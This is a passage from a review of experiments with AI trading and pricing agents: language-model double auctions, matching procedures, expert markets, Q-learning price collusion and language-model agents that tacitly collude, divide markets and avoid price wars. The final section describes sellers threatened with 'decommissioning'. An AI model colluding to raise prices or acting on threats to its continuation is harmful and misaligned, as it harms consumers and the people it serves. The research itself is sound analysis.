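Market rules also determine what traders know about one another. *Who Should Know What?* tested ten models, including several from the second half of 2026, and varied only this information. In its double auction, each agent makes only one offer. In one version, agents learn how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also see every value and cost. The table shows efficiency for five of the models.

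| Model | Rankings only | All values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

More information reduced efficiency for nine of the ten models. The agents' offers still matched the right buyers and sellers, since completing every profitable pair would have realised over 99% of the gains. The trades failed because buyers bid less than sellers asked. Suppose a buyer with a value of 90 faces a seller with a cost of 30, and each knows the other's number. The seller may ask 75 because the buyer can afford it, while the buyer bids 45 because the seller would still profit. They lose a gain of 60 because they have no second chance to compromise. For most models, the losses were largest in markets where even the last efficient trade had a large gain to divide.

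Capable models with a profit goal can therefore reach 97% or 62% efficiency in the same market, depending on what the operator reveals. All the main runs used low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might change the figures.

The order of moves mattered just as much in two-person bargaining. When both sides knew each other's values and could exchange only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4% if they responded to one. With six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%. The model and its goal were the same in both roles, so a seller's large share in the two-message version is weak evidence of how greedy it is.

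This seems to conflict with the results from Chupilkin's posted-price markets, where the side that named prices did badly. Competition may explain the difference, because his four sellers had to attract buyers who could go elsewhere, while a seller in two-person bargaining has no rival. His agents also did not know what the other side could afford.

More information helped in some other settings. When two agents exchanged ten kinds of goods, knowing exact values helped them find better trades, and nine of the ten models realised more of the possible gains. The effect of a disclosure rule thus depends on whether agents have more trouble finding a good trade or agreeing on its terms.

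### Matching without prices

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compares free negotiation with formal procedures for assigning partners, such as job seekers to companies. Each of the five agents on one side needed one partner from the five on the other side. The agents were GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each combination of model, preferences, setting and procedure ran 100 times.

In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or reject. In the formal procedures, agents on one side submitted a ranking and a program determined the matches. Under deferred acceptance, the program sends each applicant to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps its favourite applicant and rejects the others, who then go to their next choice. The outcome is stable if no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the partners they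 got.

Deferred acceptance produced stable outcomes in at least 86% of trials in every condition. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the best condition reached only 60%. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, reaching stability in 99% or 100% of trials in a few conditions. The formal procedures have a built-in advantage. They replace up to 30 rounds of decisions on both sides with a single ranking from one side, so agents have fewer chances to make mistakes, as in the call market.

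The procedures also changed how honestly agents reported their preferences. Under deferred acceptance, applicants cannot gain by misreporting. In two markets copied from a human experiment, the language models reported truthfully 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final immediately, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. Language models often misreported under this procedure, and doing so frequently got them a better partner. Their honesty under deferred acceptance was therefore partly a response to the rules and might not carry over to another market.

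The theory did not predict everything. Lying again cannot help applicants under a procedure called top trading cycles, in which they in effect swap their priorities. Yet Gemini told the truth less often under this procedure than under a variant of deferred acceptance that sometimes rewards lying. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt, although the underlying problem was identical. Across all procedures, outcomes were efficient in 60% of trials when the prompt described a job market and in 67% when it described school or nursery places.

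### When sellers know more than buyers

The experiments so far gave agents a fixed goal, usually their own profit. Erlei and Meub (2026) varied both the rules and the goals in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Their market resembles car repair, where the customer cannot tell which repair the car needs. The four experts and four customers were all GPT-5.1 agents. Each customer has a small or a large problem with equal probability. The expert can provide a treatment that costs 2 and fixes only small problems, or one that costs 6 and fixes both kinds. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

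Without special rules, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A verifiability rule makes experts charge for the treatment they provide, and a liability rule makes them solve the customer's problem. The prompt either gave experts no explicit goal or told them to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer.

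In one-round markets, every customer took part under the liability rule, whatever the experts' goal. Goals then mainly affected prices and who received the gains. Without special rules, almost all customers stayed out unless experts aimed for the highest combined payoff. Liability made goals matter less for efficiency because it removed the harmful option.

Erlei and Meub compared markets with no special rules and markets with verifiability over 16 rounds. The table shows results for markets where customers could not recognise experts from earlier rounds. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a large problem. Efficiency here is the gain over staying out of the market, as a share of the maximum possible gain.

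| Experts' goal | Undertreatment, no special rules | Efficiency, no special rules | Efficiency, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 100% | 47% | 9% |
| Own payoff | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Fairness | 2% | 89% | 75% |
| Combined payoff | 6% | 87% | 95% |
| People | 73% | 13% | 34% |

Here the goal made a much larger difference than the rule. Changing one sentence in the prompt almost eliminated undertreatment, while experts that pursued their own payoff still undertreated customers under verifiability. The rule raised efficiency among people and among experts that sought the highest combined payoff, but lowered it in the other three groups.

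GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked for low prices, which helps to explain this result. In theory, verifiability works because customers can compare the profit on each treatment and avoid experts who earn more from the cheap one. In the one-round markets with verifiability, experts with no stated goal charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, for profits of 2 and 1. A customer should therefore expect the cheap treatment, which works half the time and is worth 5 on average, leaving a gain of 1 after paying the price of 4. Customers would have received 1.6 by staying out, but all of them entered.

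Without verifiability, the experts that sought the highest combined payoff charged so little that they lost money on average, so a business could not realistically follow their example. The study also uses only one language model, and others may respond differently to the same goals and rules.

### Towards realistic marketplaces

AI agents have also begun to trade real goods. *Who Should Know What?* describes Project Deal, a week-long experiment in December 2025 in which about 70 people let Claude agents buy and sell for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The number of deals does not measure the market's efficiency, which depends on what each item was worth to everyone who might have bought it.

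Simulations can supply those values while keeping more detail from a real marketplace. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built one at Microsoft, *Magentic Marketplace*, in which agents represent both customers and businesses such as restaurants. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The best models came close to the best possible outcome, but only when the search system was ideal, and performance fell sharply as the market grew.

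All the models also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. A business could therefore beat a rival's better offer by answering first. The customers' agents have this bias, but it favours fast businesses only because proposals arrive one at a time. A marketplace that collected all proposals before showing them would probably remove the reward for speed, although the agents might then favour whichever proposal was listed first.

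## High prices from learning algorithms: strategy or learning error?

Unlike the language models in earlier sections, which had knowledge from their training text, a Q-learning algorithm starts with no knowledge. It tries prices at random, records the profits and gradually favours the most profitable prices. When two of these algorithms compete, they often charge well above the Nash price. They may have learned to answer a price cut with lower prices, which makes cutting unprofitable, or they may have failed to learn that cutting would be profitable.

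### How Q-learning works in a pricing game

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning algorithms set prices for two firms with similar but not identical products. Tran and Yu later used the same market, which has a unit cost of 1, a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price.

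The algorithm's memory goes back one period. The two prices from that period are its "state", so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. For each state, the algorithm keeps an estimate of how much each of the 15 prices would earn in the long run, which makes 3,375 estimates in all. Each period has four steps.

1. The algorithm looks up the state, which is last period's pair of prices.
2. It chooses a price. This is either the price with the highest estimate in that state or, some of the time, a random one.
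3. It collects its profit and sees what the rival charged, which gives the next state.
4. It updates the estimate for the price it has just charged and leaves the other 3,374 alone.

The update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest experience:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ is again the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 6.00. The algorithm earns 0.30 and reaches a state where its best estimate is 6.20. The latest experience is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the estimate rises to 6.03.

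The last term lets an algorithm learn to avoid price cuts without any concept of punishment. If a cut tends to lead to states in which the rival charges little, the low estimates for those states reduce the estimate for the cut.

Random choices are called exploration, and they become rarer over time. With Calvano and colleagues' main settings, they make up 67% of choices after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Through exploration alone, an algorithm tries each price about 20 times in each state.

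### Price cuts that the rival answered

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each until neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. Average profits then scored 0.85 on the outcome index. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the score stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

They then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, to whatever price earned the most given the rival's current price. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it cost the firm that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits.

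The response to small price cuts was even clearer, because in the next period both algorithms went below the price the experimenters had imposed. Algorithms that were simply drifting back to their earlier prices would not do this. The algorithms also had little to gain by playing differently. In about half of the sessions, neither could have earned more by switching to another strategy against its rival, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%.

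Changes to the design moved profits mostly in the direction that the theory of collusion predicts.

| Design | Outcome index (profits) |
|---|---|
| Two firms, main settings | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two less patient firms (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |
| Two trained algorithms, just after a change of partner | about 0.20 |

The 0.16 is close to competitive, since the 15 prices do not include the exact Nash price and an algorithm that picks the next price up scores about 0.12. Algorithms without memory also earned only slightly more than that.

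When trained algorithms met new partners, their gain over Nash profits collapsed at first, then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Each pair had therefore learned its own way of coordinating, so algorithms from different suppliers may not collude as easily as copies of one program. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise found that prices stayed near competitive levels when a Q-learner faced a language model.

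### A high price with no threat behind it

High prices also appear where punishment is impossible. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) discusses experiments by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes with two kinds of algorithms. Some had no memory of past prices, so they could not retaliate. Others took only current profit into account, so the prospect of retaliation could not deter them. Both kinds still settled on prices well above cost.

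For example, suppose two firms with a unit cost of 1 can each charge either 2.00 or 1.80. Their 100 customers buy from the cheaper firm and split evenly if the prices are equal. Each firm earns 50 if both charge 2.00 and 40 if both charge 1.80. If only one charges 1.80, it earns 80 and the other earns nothing. A firm therefore earns more by charging 1.80, whatever its rival charges.

Both firms use Q-learning without memory, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no weight on future profits, so the estimate for each price is a running average of profits. The algorithms never choose at random, but their estimates start far too high, at 100 for a price of 2.00 and 90 for a price of 1.80. Whichever price a firm tries earns less than estimated, which lowers the estimate, and the firm then tries the other price. Computer scientists call this way of exploring "optimistic initialization".

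| Round | Price at both firms | Profit each | New estimate for 2.00 | New estimate for 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 50 | 62.5 | 65 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 40 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 50 | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 50 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 50 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 40 | 51.6 | 46.3 |
| 9 onwards | 2.00 | 50 | falls towards 50 | 46.3 |

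From round 9 on, both firms always charge 2.00. Either could raise its profit to 80 by undercutting the other, but neither has ever earned that profit, because each time one firm tried 1.80, the other was trying it too. Neither firm would punish the other for cutting its price.

Small changes can undo this outcome. If the second firm starts with estimates of 85 for 2.00 and 100 for 1.80, the firms' prices no longer move together and both end up at 1.80. One random experiment after round 9 also leads both firms to 1.80. The firm that tries 1.80 earns 80, which raises its estimate for that price to about 63, and it keeps undercutting until its rival, now earning nothing, switches too.

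### Exploration, updating and coupling

The example combines three explanations economists have given for high prices without punishment. One is too little exploration. In a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, firms chose quantities instead of prices, and algorithms without memory or foresight restricted output even more than algorithms that had both. Calvano and colleagues suspect that exploration faded too quickly in that study for the algorithms to learn properly.

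Another explanation for the high prices is the update rule. Standard Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it has charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared this with "synchronous" algorithms, which also calculate what every other price would have earned. In the example, a synchronous algorithm would calculate in round 1 that 1.80 would have earned 80, and in round 2 that 2.00 would have earned nothing. Both firms would charge 1.80 from round 2 on. But this calculation requires knowing how many customers the firm would have had at prices it didn't charge, which a real firm may not know.

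The third is that the algorithms' learning becomes synchronised, as in the first four rounds of the example. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) finds that learning algorithms periodically coordinate on actions that are more profitable than Nash play. According to Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms in that paper have no memory and keep alternating between cooperating and undercutting. They alternate because the estimate for undercutting changes faster than the estimate for cooperating, and they stop alternating when they explore enough at random.

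In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call high prices of this kind "spurious" collusion, and reserve "genuine" for prices sustained by a threat of punishment. They tested both ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Without memory, algorithms that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with optimistic starting estimates settled much higher. The same difference appeared when the algorithms had memory but put almost no weight on future profits. Patient algorithms with memory that explored at random earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

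This is good evidence that the 2020 result does not come from optimistic starting estimates. It is weaker evidence about the algorithms that companies use, because random pricing costs money and a company may not allow much of it. Calvano and colleagues argued in the 2020 paper that firms would soon drop algorithms that fail badly at maximising profit. But each firm in the example earns 50, compared with 40 under competition, so its owner would have little reason to drop the algorithm.

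### What a punishment-like response proves

Epivent and Lambin pointed out that the algorithms in the 2020 experiment also lower their prices after a rival *raises* its price. A firm that charges more loses customers to its rival, so the rival has no reason to discourage the increase. The price cuts may therefore be a reaction to any unusual pair of prices rather than a penalty for cheating.

Calvano and colleagues reply that the collusion is still genuine, since the textbook "grim trigger" strategy also has firms return to Nash prices for good after any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards. But they admit it is puzzling that algorithms that learn by trial and error punish price increases. Their own 2020 results fit the criticism. In one session that they mapped in full, the algorithms moved towards low prices from every pair of prices except the usual one before raising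 them again.

The forced price cut shows that undercutting is unprofitable, which is enough for collusion as Harrington defines it, even if the response is indiscriminate. It does not show that the threat of that response caused the high prices. Most of the gain over Nash profits disappears when the algorithms have no memory of past prices or give little weight to future profits, which is stronger evidence that the threat matters.

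Even those comparisons do not fully separate strategy from learning error, because both changes also affect learning. Without memory, an algorithm has 15 estimates to learn instead of 3,375, so it can update each one far more often. A lower δ gives new information more weight relative to old. Calvano and colleagues suggest this is why profits in their data rise slightly again as δ falls below 0.35. Collusion cannot explain that rise, since less patient firms should find it harder to collude.

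### One trading market, two mechanisms

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both kinds of outcome with the same algorithm in the same market. In each period, two Q-learning speculators know the value of a new asset and decide how much to trade. Noise traders place random orders. Other investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders.

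In the main simulations, 500 units of net buying raise the price by about 1. If the asset is worth 1 more than average, the theoretical benchmarks imply these orders and profits.

| Speculators' behaviour | Orders | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 167 each | 56 each |
| Cartel | 125 each | 62.5 each |
| One leaves the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | 70 and 47 |

Cartel members limit their orders because their own buying pushes up the price they pay. The speculators cannot see each other's orders, so each can detect cheating only from the price. In the table, the larger order raises the price by an extra 0.125. When noise is low (a standard deviation of 0.1 units), random orders typically move the price by 0.0002, so cheating is obvious. They typically move it by 0.2 when noise is high (100 units), which makes cheating hard to distinguish from chance.

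Each algorithm's state consists of the last price and the values of the last and current assets. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each noise level and then forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for one period.

| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per speculator | about 54 | about 54 |
| Rival's response to the forced deviation | Trades aggressively next period | None |
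| Effect of slightly more noise on profits | Lowers them | Raises them |
| Effect of more patience on profits | Raises them | Little |

For comparison, the benchmarks put average profits at about 49 under Nash and 55 in a cartel.

In the low-noise market, the algorithms followed something close to a trigger strategy. They ignored very small price disturbances and responded with similar force to all larger ones. After a forced deviation, both speculators traded aggressively and lost money. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the algorithms' state, the excess profits disappeared.

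In the high-noise market, a speculator that deviated made more money and its rival did not respond. The algorithms kept their orders small because they had underestimated the profit from large ones. Suppose a speculator buys while noise traders buy 100 units, which raises the price by 0.2. This costs the speculator 25 on an order of 125 and 37.5 on an order of 187.5. After a large loss, the algorithm lowers its estimate for that order and stops placing it, so later results never correct the estimate. A lucky gain has no such lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing the order until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so the algorithm abandons too many of them, which Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning".

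They describe the low-noise mechanism as "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise one as "artificial stupidity", but count both as collusion. Their definition requires only that traders earn more than in the Nash equilibrium and that each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Under Harrington's definition, only the low-noise market is collusive. Brown (2025), in the opinion column *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" where there is no agreement or intent.

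These simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, so no firm could train an algorithm this way by live trading. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train trading algorithms in simulated markets first. This answers the objection for over-pruning, because an algorithm could carry it over from training to live trading. The reply is less convincing for trigger strategies, because the pricing algorithms in the 2020 experiment lost most of their coordination when matched with new partners.

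### When the market selects the mechanism

Under identical conditions, some of Frick's simulations produced high prices with effective punishments and others produced high prices without them, so the difference was due to chance. In the trading market, the outcome depended on the amount of noise, with nearly all sessions ending in trigger strategies at the lowest noise levels and in over-pruning at the highest.

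The learning program, its goal and the trading rules were the same throughout. Noise traders are part of what Vernon Smith calls the environment, so a change in the environment alone replaced collusion with a shared learning error. An auditor who tested the program in a quiet market would correctly report that it punishes cheating, but that finding wouldn't hold in a noisy market. Nor could the auditor tell from the program's code or its average profit of 54 which mechanism was at work in a third market.

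Dou and colleagues found over-pruning even when noise was low, if few investors traded against deviations from the average value. In their theory, the mechanism depends on the strength of these investors relative to the weight that the market maker puts on accurate prices. A change in how the market sets prices could therefore also switch the mechanism, although their simulations varied only the investors. The trading market that Tran and Yu describe has no such investors, and their Q-learners enforced collusion in pricing but not in trading.

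The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Hiding past prices would break up the low-noise cartel, because the algorithms could no longer detect cheating. It would probably do little in the noisy market, where they already make almost no use of past prices. The algorithms in that market need to learn what large orders actually earn. Tran and Yu removed the over-pruning bias by also updating the estimates for orders the algorithm had not placed.

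## Evidence that language-model agents collude

Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning requires, and in the same two-firm market they can charge well above the Nash price within 300 periods. In some experiments, researchers kept the market the same and changed only a few words in the agents' instructions, and prices changed substantially. This is the best evidence that the agents themselves can cause high prices.

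### High prices without instructions to collude

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning (unit cost 1, Nash price about 1.47, monopoly price about 1.92). Each period, an agent sees its own cost, sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and the notes it wrote in the previous period. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but does not mention collusion or retaliation, give the demand formula or reveal that the rival is a program. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

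Most of the runs used an early version of GPT-4, the only one of five models that found the monopoly price when it had the market to itself. A model that failed this test might also charge too much against a rival by mistake.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In both, they asked the agent for long-run profit and encouraged it to explore. In the "profitability prompt", they also warned it against actions that "undermine profitability". In the "undercutting prompt", they instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

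With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between Nash and monopoly. With the profitability prompt, they were significantly higher, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Prices in some of these runs exceeded the monopoly price. A well-run cartel would not charge that much, because both firms would earn more by charging less, so part of the increase in those runs must be a mistake.

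The gap arises because the wording of the prompts changed how agents used a fact about demand that they already knew. Only the undercutting prompt states this fact, but when Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, both groups answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and also found that the prompt's wording affected prices. In the runs with a unit cost of 1, prices averaged 1.73 with the profitability prompt, which is above the Nash price, and 1.40 with the undercutting prompt, which is below it. Evidently, not all language models price above the Nash level with the undercutting prompt, as GPT-4 did.

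Newer models still show this tendency. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. Average profits were 43% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

Agents also earned high profits under different trading rules. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Both agents valued the item equally, so competition should push the bids up to that value. Together, the agents kept 23% of the item's value when their prompt mentioned the benefit of low bids, but about 1% when it mentioned the benefit of high bids. So prompt wording matters in auctions too, and the prompt favoring low bids led to a substantial loss for the seller.

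### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues suspected that agents avoid price cuts because they expect a price war. The agents' written plans contain 88,419 sentences, but only 239 mention a price war. Of these, 221 are about avoiding one, and about 60% of those come from agents given the profitability prompt.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, the researchers returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. They did this 3,024 times. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, or about 4 cents where the monopoly markup is 92 cents. The effect was larger for agents with the undercutting prompt (0.058) than for those with the profitability prompt (0.020), perhaps because the second group was already avoiding price wars.

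The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, which could itself have changed the price. Fish and colleagues therefore ran a second version that erased the same notes but inserted a plan to undercut the rival, and prices fell by 0.038. Erasing notes cannot explain why prices rose in one version and fell in the other, so the content of the plan must matter. The test covers only the next price after the change, in periods 2 to 13, so it does not show how much of the high price in the last 50 periods comes from fear of a price war.

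Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the price data by estimating how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous period. If the rival's price had been 10 cents lower, an agent with the profitability prompt charged about 1 cent less, and one with the undercutting prompt about 0.2 cents less. The agents' prices were also sticky, so these responses took several periods to fade. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward–punishment scheme.

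However, a firm that never punishes would show the same pattern. When a rival cuts its price, a firm's most profitable price for the current period also falls. Under this market's demand formula, a rival's cut from 1.80 to 1.70 lowers that price from about 1.61 to 1.57, or 4 cents for a 10-cent cut. GPT-4's responses were smaller than that. Garra's results also weaken the punishment reading, because DeepSeek-V3.1 responded more strongly to its rival with the undercutting prompt, which produced the lower prices. The inserted plans are therefore better evidence than the price data. They show that an agent charges more when its plan is to avoid a price war, whether or not its rival would start one.

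### Dividing two markets

Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same language model choose how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds. The price of each good is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the two firms' total output of it. In the main version, a unit of good A costs the first firm 40 and the second firm 50, and the costs are reversed for good B.

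In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each firm ended up as the only producer of the good it made more cheaply. The table compares the Nash outcome with a full division, in which each firm makes only one good and chooses the most profitable output. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

| Outcome | Output of each good | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus per good |
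|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 47 from the cheaper firm, 27 from the other | 63 | 1,444 | 1,344 |
| Full division | 60 from the cheaper firm | 70 | 1,800 | 900 |

Consumer surplus in the GPT-4.1 run was about 73% of the Nash level, not far above the 67% that full division implies.

Full division is not a Nash outcome, because a firm that produced 20 units of its rival's good would earn an extra 200 that round, even though the good's price would fall to 60. Yet the firms in this run never returned to a good they had abandoned. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. Staying out would be sensible if returning led both firms to Nash play from then on, since each would lose 356 in every later round.

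Agents may have reasons to stay out of a market other than fear of retaliation. With these costs, dividing the goods is also the cheapest way to produce them, and most of what consumers lose goes to the firms as profit. Agents also read in the prompt that producing little or none of a good may be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high". An agent might also drop a good after early losses and never find out that it had become profitable, much as Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms stopped placing large orders.

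Cost differences are the easiest explanation to test, but they don't fully account for the division of goods. GPT-4.1 still divided the goods in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, and Lin and colleagues report significant division when every unit cost 50. The other explanations remain open because nobody tested them by forcing a firm back into its rival's market. It is more puzzling that the agents stayed out of these markets given that the prompt strongly encourages them to test changes of 15 to 20 units, about the size of the most profitable re-entry. At least one agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did consider going back to a good it had dropped.

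Lin and colleagues tested six models. Many divided the goods, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm consumers. Specialisation alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues used the same pricing market as Fish and colleagues, with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They ran each condition 10 times for up to 1,000 periods. The prompt sets the weight on future profit (δ) to 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones.

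The table sorts their changes by the part of the market they affect, using Vernon Smith's scheme. Every row starts from two patient sellers that can see each other's past prices.

| Change | What it affects | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both sellers short-sighted | Agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One seller short-sighted | Agents | 1.62 | 10% |
| One seller uses a smaller model | Agents | 1.78 | 21% |
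| One seller cannot see its rival's prices | Market rules | 1.58 | 7% |
| Three sellers | Environment | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four sellers | Environment | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five sellers | Environment | 1.51 | 3% |

Patient sellers keep prices above the Nash equilibrium, as the theory of collusion predicts. When two of them charge 1.80, either could earn about 11% more in the current period by cutting its price to 1.61, but neither does. Short-sighted sellers take such gains, and their prices end up at the Nash level. The market is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the agents' instructions.

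The mixed pair fits the theory less well. In the model behind Keppo and colleagues' predictions, collusion requires both sellers to be patient, so prices should fall to the Nash level if either is short-sighted. But prices stayed 10% above that level, about midway between those of the other two pairs. The patient seller may have acted as a price leader. If it knows that its rival will always choose the best price for the current period, its most profitable price is about 1.64, and the rival's best reply is about 1.55. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. Most of the 10% gap can therefore arise without any threat of punishment.

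Instructions about patience do not always affect prices. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to their undercutting prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. GPT-4's average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and its plans mentioned price wars more often. Preferring earlier profit is a much milder instruction than ignoring the future altogether, which may explain why it had less effect on prices.

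Keppo and colleagues attribute the effect of unequal data to weaker monitoring, because a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably detect a price cut. But they did not test a pair in which neither seller sees the other's prices, so the fall from 22% to 7% could come from the inequality or just from the missing data.

Keppo and colleagues compare the figures for three, four and five sellers with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. These figures need a different benchmark. As more sellers enter, the Nash price falls, while the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, rises because there are more products to choose from. The next table recalculates both prices from the demand formula. The outcome index is again 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

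| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Actual price | Above own Nash price | Outcome index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.26 |

With five sellers, prices seemed almost competitive at 3%, but they are 15% above the Nash price for five sellers. The 15% is an understatement, because the prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues report the lowest one in the final period. With three sellers, the price was exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, although the sellers may have settled there because it is a round number. Measured against the Nash price for each number of sellers, prices still fall a long way towards Nash when there are more than three sellers, even though the model and its instructions stay the same.

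Changing either the agents or the market can therefore remove most of the price increase. The 22% increase depends on both the sellers' patience and their small number, so neither is the sole cause.

In a check with GPT-5 mini (five runs per condition), prices for the three combinations of patience fell in the same order as with DeepSeek, but their levels were very different. Unequal data lowered the price less than a single short-sighted seller did, whereas with DeepSeek it lowered the price more. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. They earned only about 7% more than at Nash, while the monopoly price would have earned them about 51% more. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05 and earned about a tenth of Nash profits. GPT-5 mini thus responds to instructions about patience in the expected direction but misses both the Nash and monopoly benchmarks, so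 it is risky to treat the size of a price increase as a measure of the degree of collusion.

### Is it enough to measure the harm?

Keppo and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether high prices appear and last, and they do not try to establish why their agents charge them. In their view, high prices harm consumers whatever the reasoning behind them. Neither researchers nor the firms that use language models can see how the models reach their decisions. Courts cannot read the minds of human executives either, so competition policy targets conduct.

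This is a good argument against waiting for a theory of machine thought before acting. But besides prices and thoughts, researchers can also measure how a seller responds when a rival undercuts it. That response is also conduct, and they can observe it by forcing the rival to cut its price, without knowing how the model works internally.

Whether the policies that Keppo and colleagues discuss would work also depends on the cause of the high prices. They see their results as support for limits on data sharing between competitors, reasoning that sellers need each other's prices to detect cheating. If the sellers were not watching for cheating, there would be much less reason to expect such limits to work. A high average price shows that consumers are paying too much, if the benchmark is right, but it does not show which change would lower the price.

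### Sellers that can talk to each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave sellers a more direct way to collude by letting each seller, in some sessions, send one message per round to all the other sellers. Five sellers with a cost of 80 and five buyers with a value of 100 traded metal over 30 rounds, one lot per trader per round. After each round, the program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price at the midpoint. All the traders in the comparisons below were GPT-4.1 agents.

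Some sellers with messages also received a note from their "CEO" saying that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades, and that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not maintain healthy margins. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals, and the profits are totals for all five sellers.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 613 (385 to 919) |
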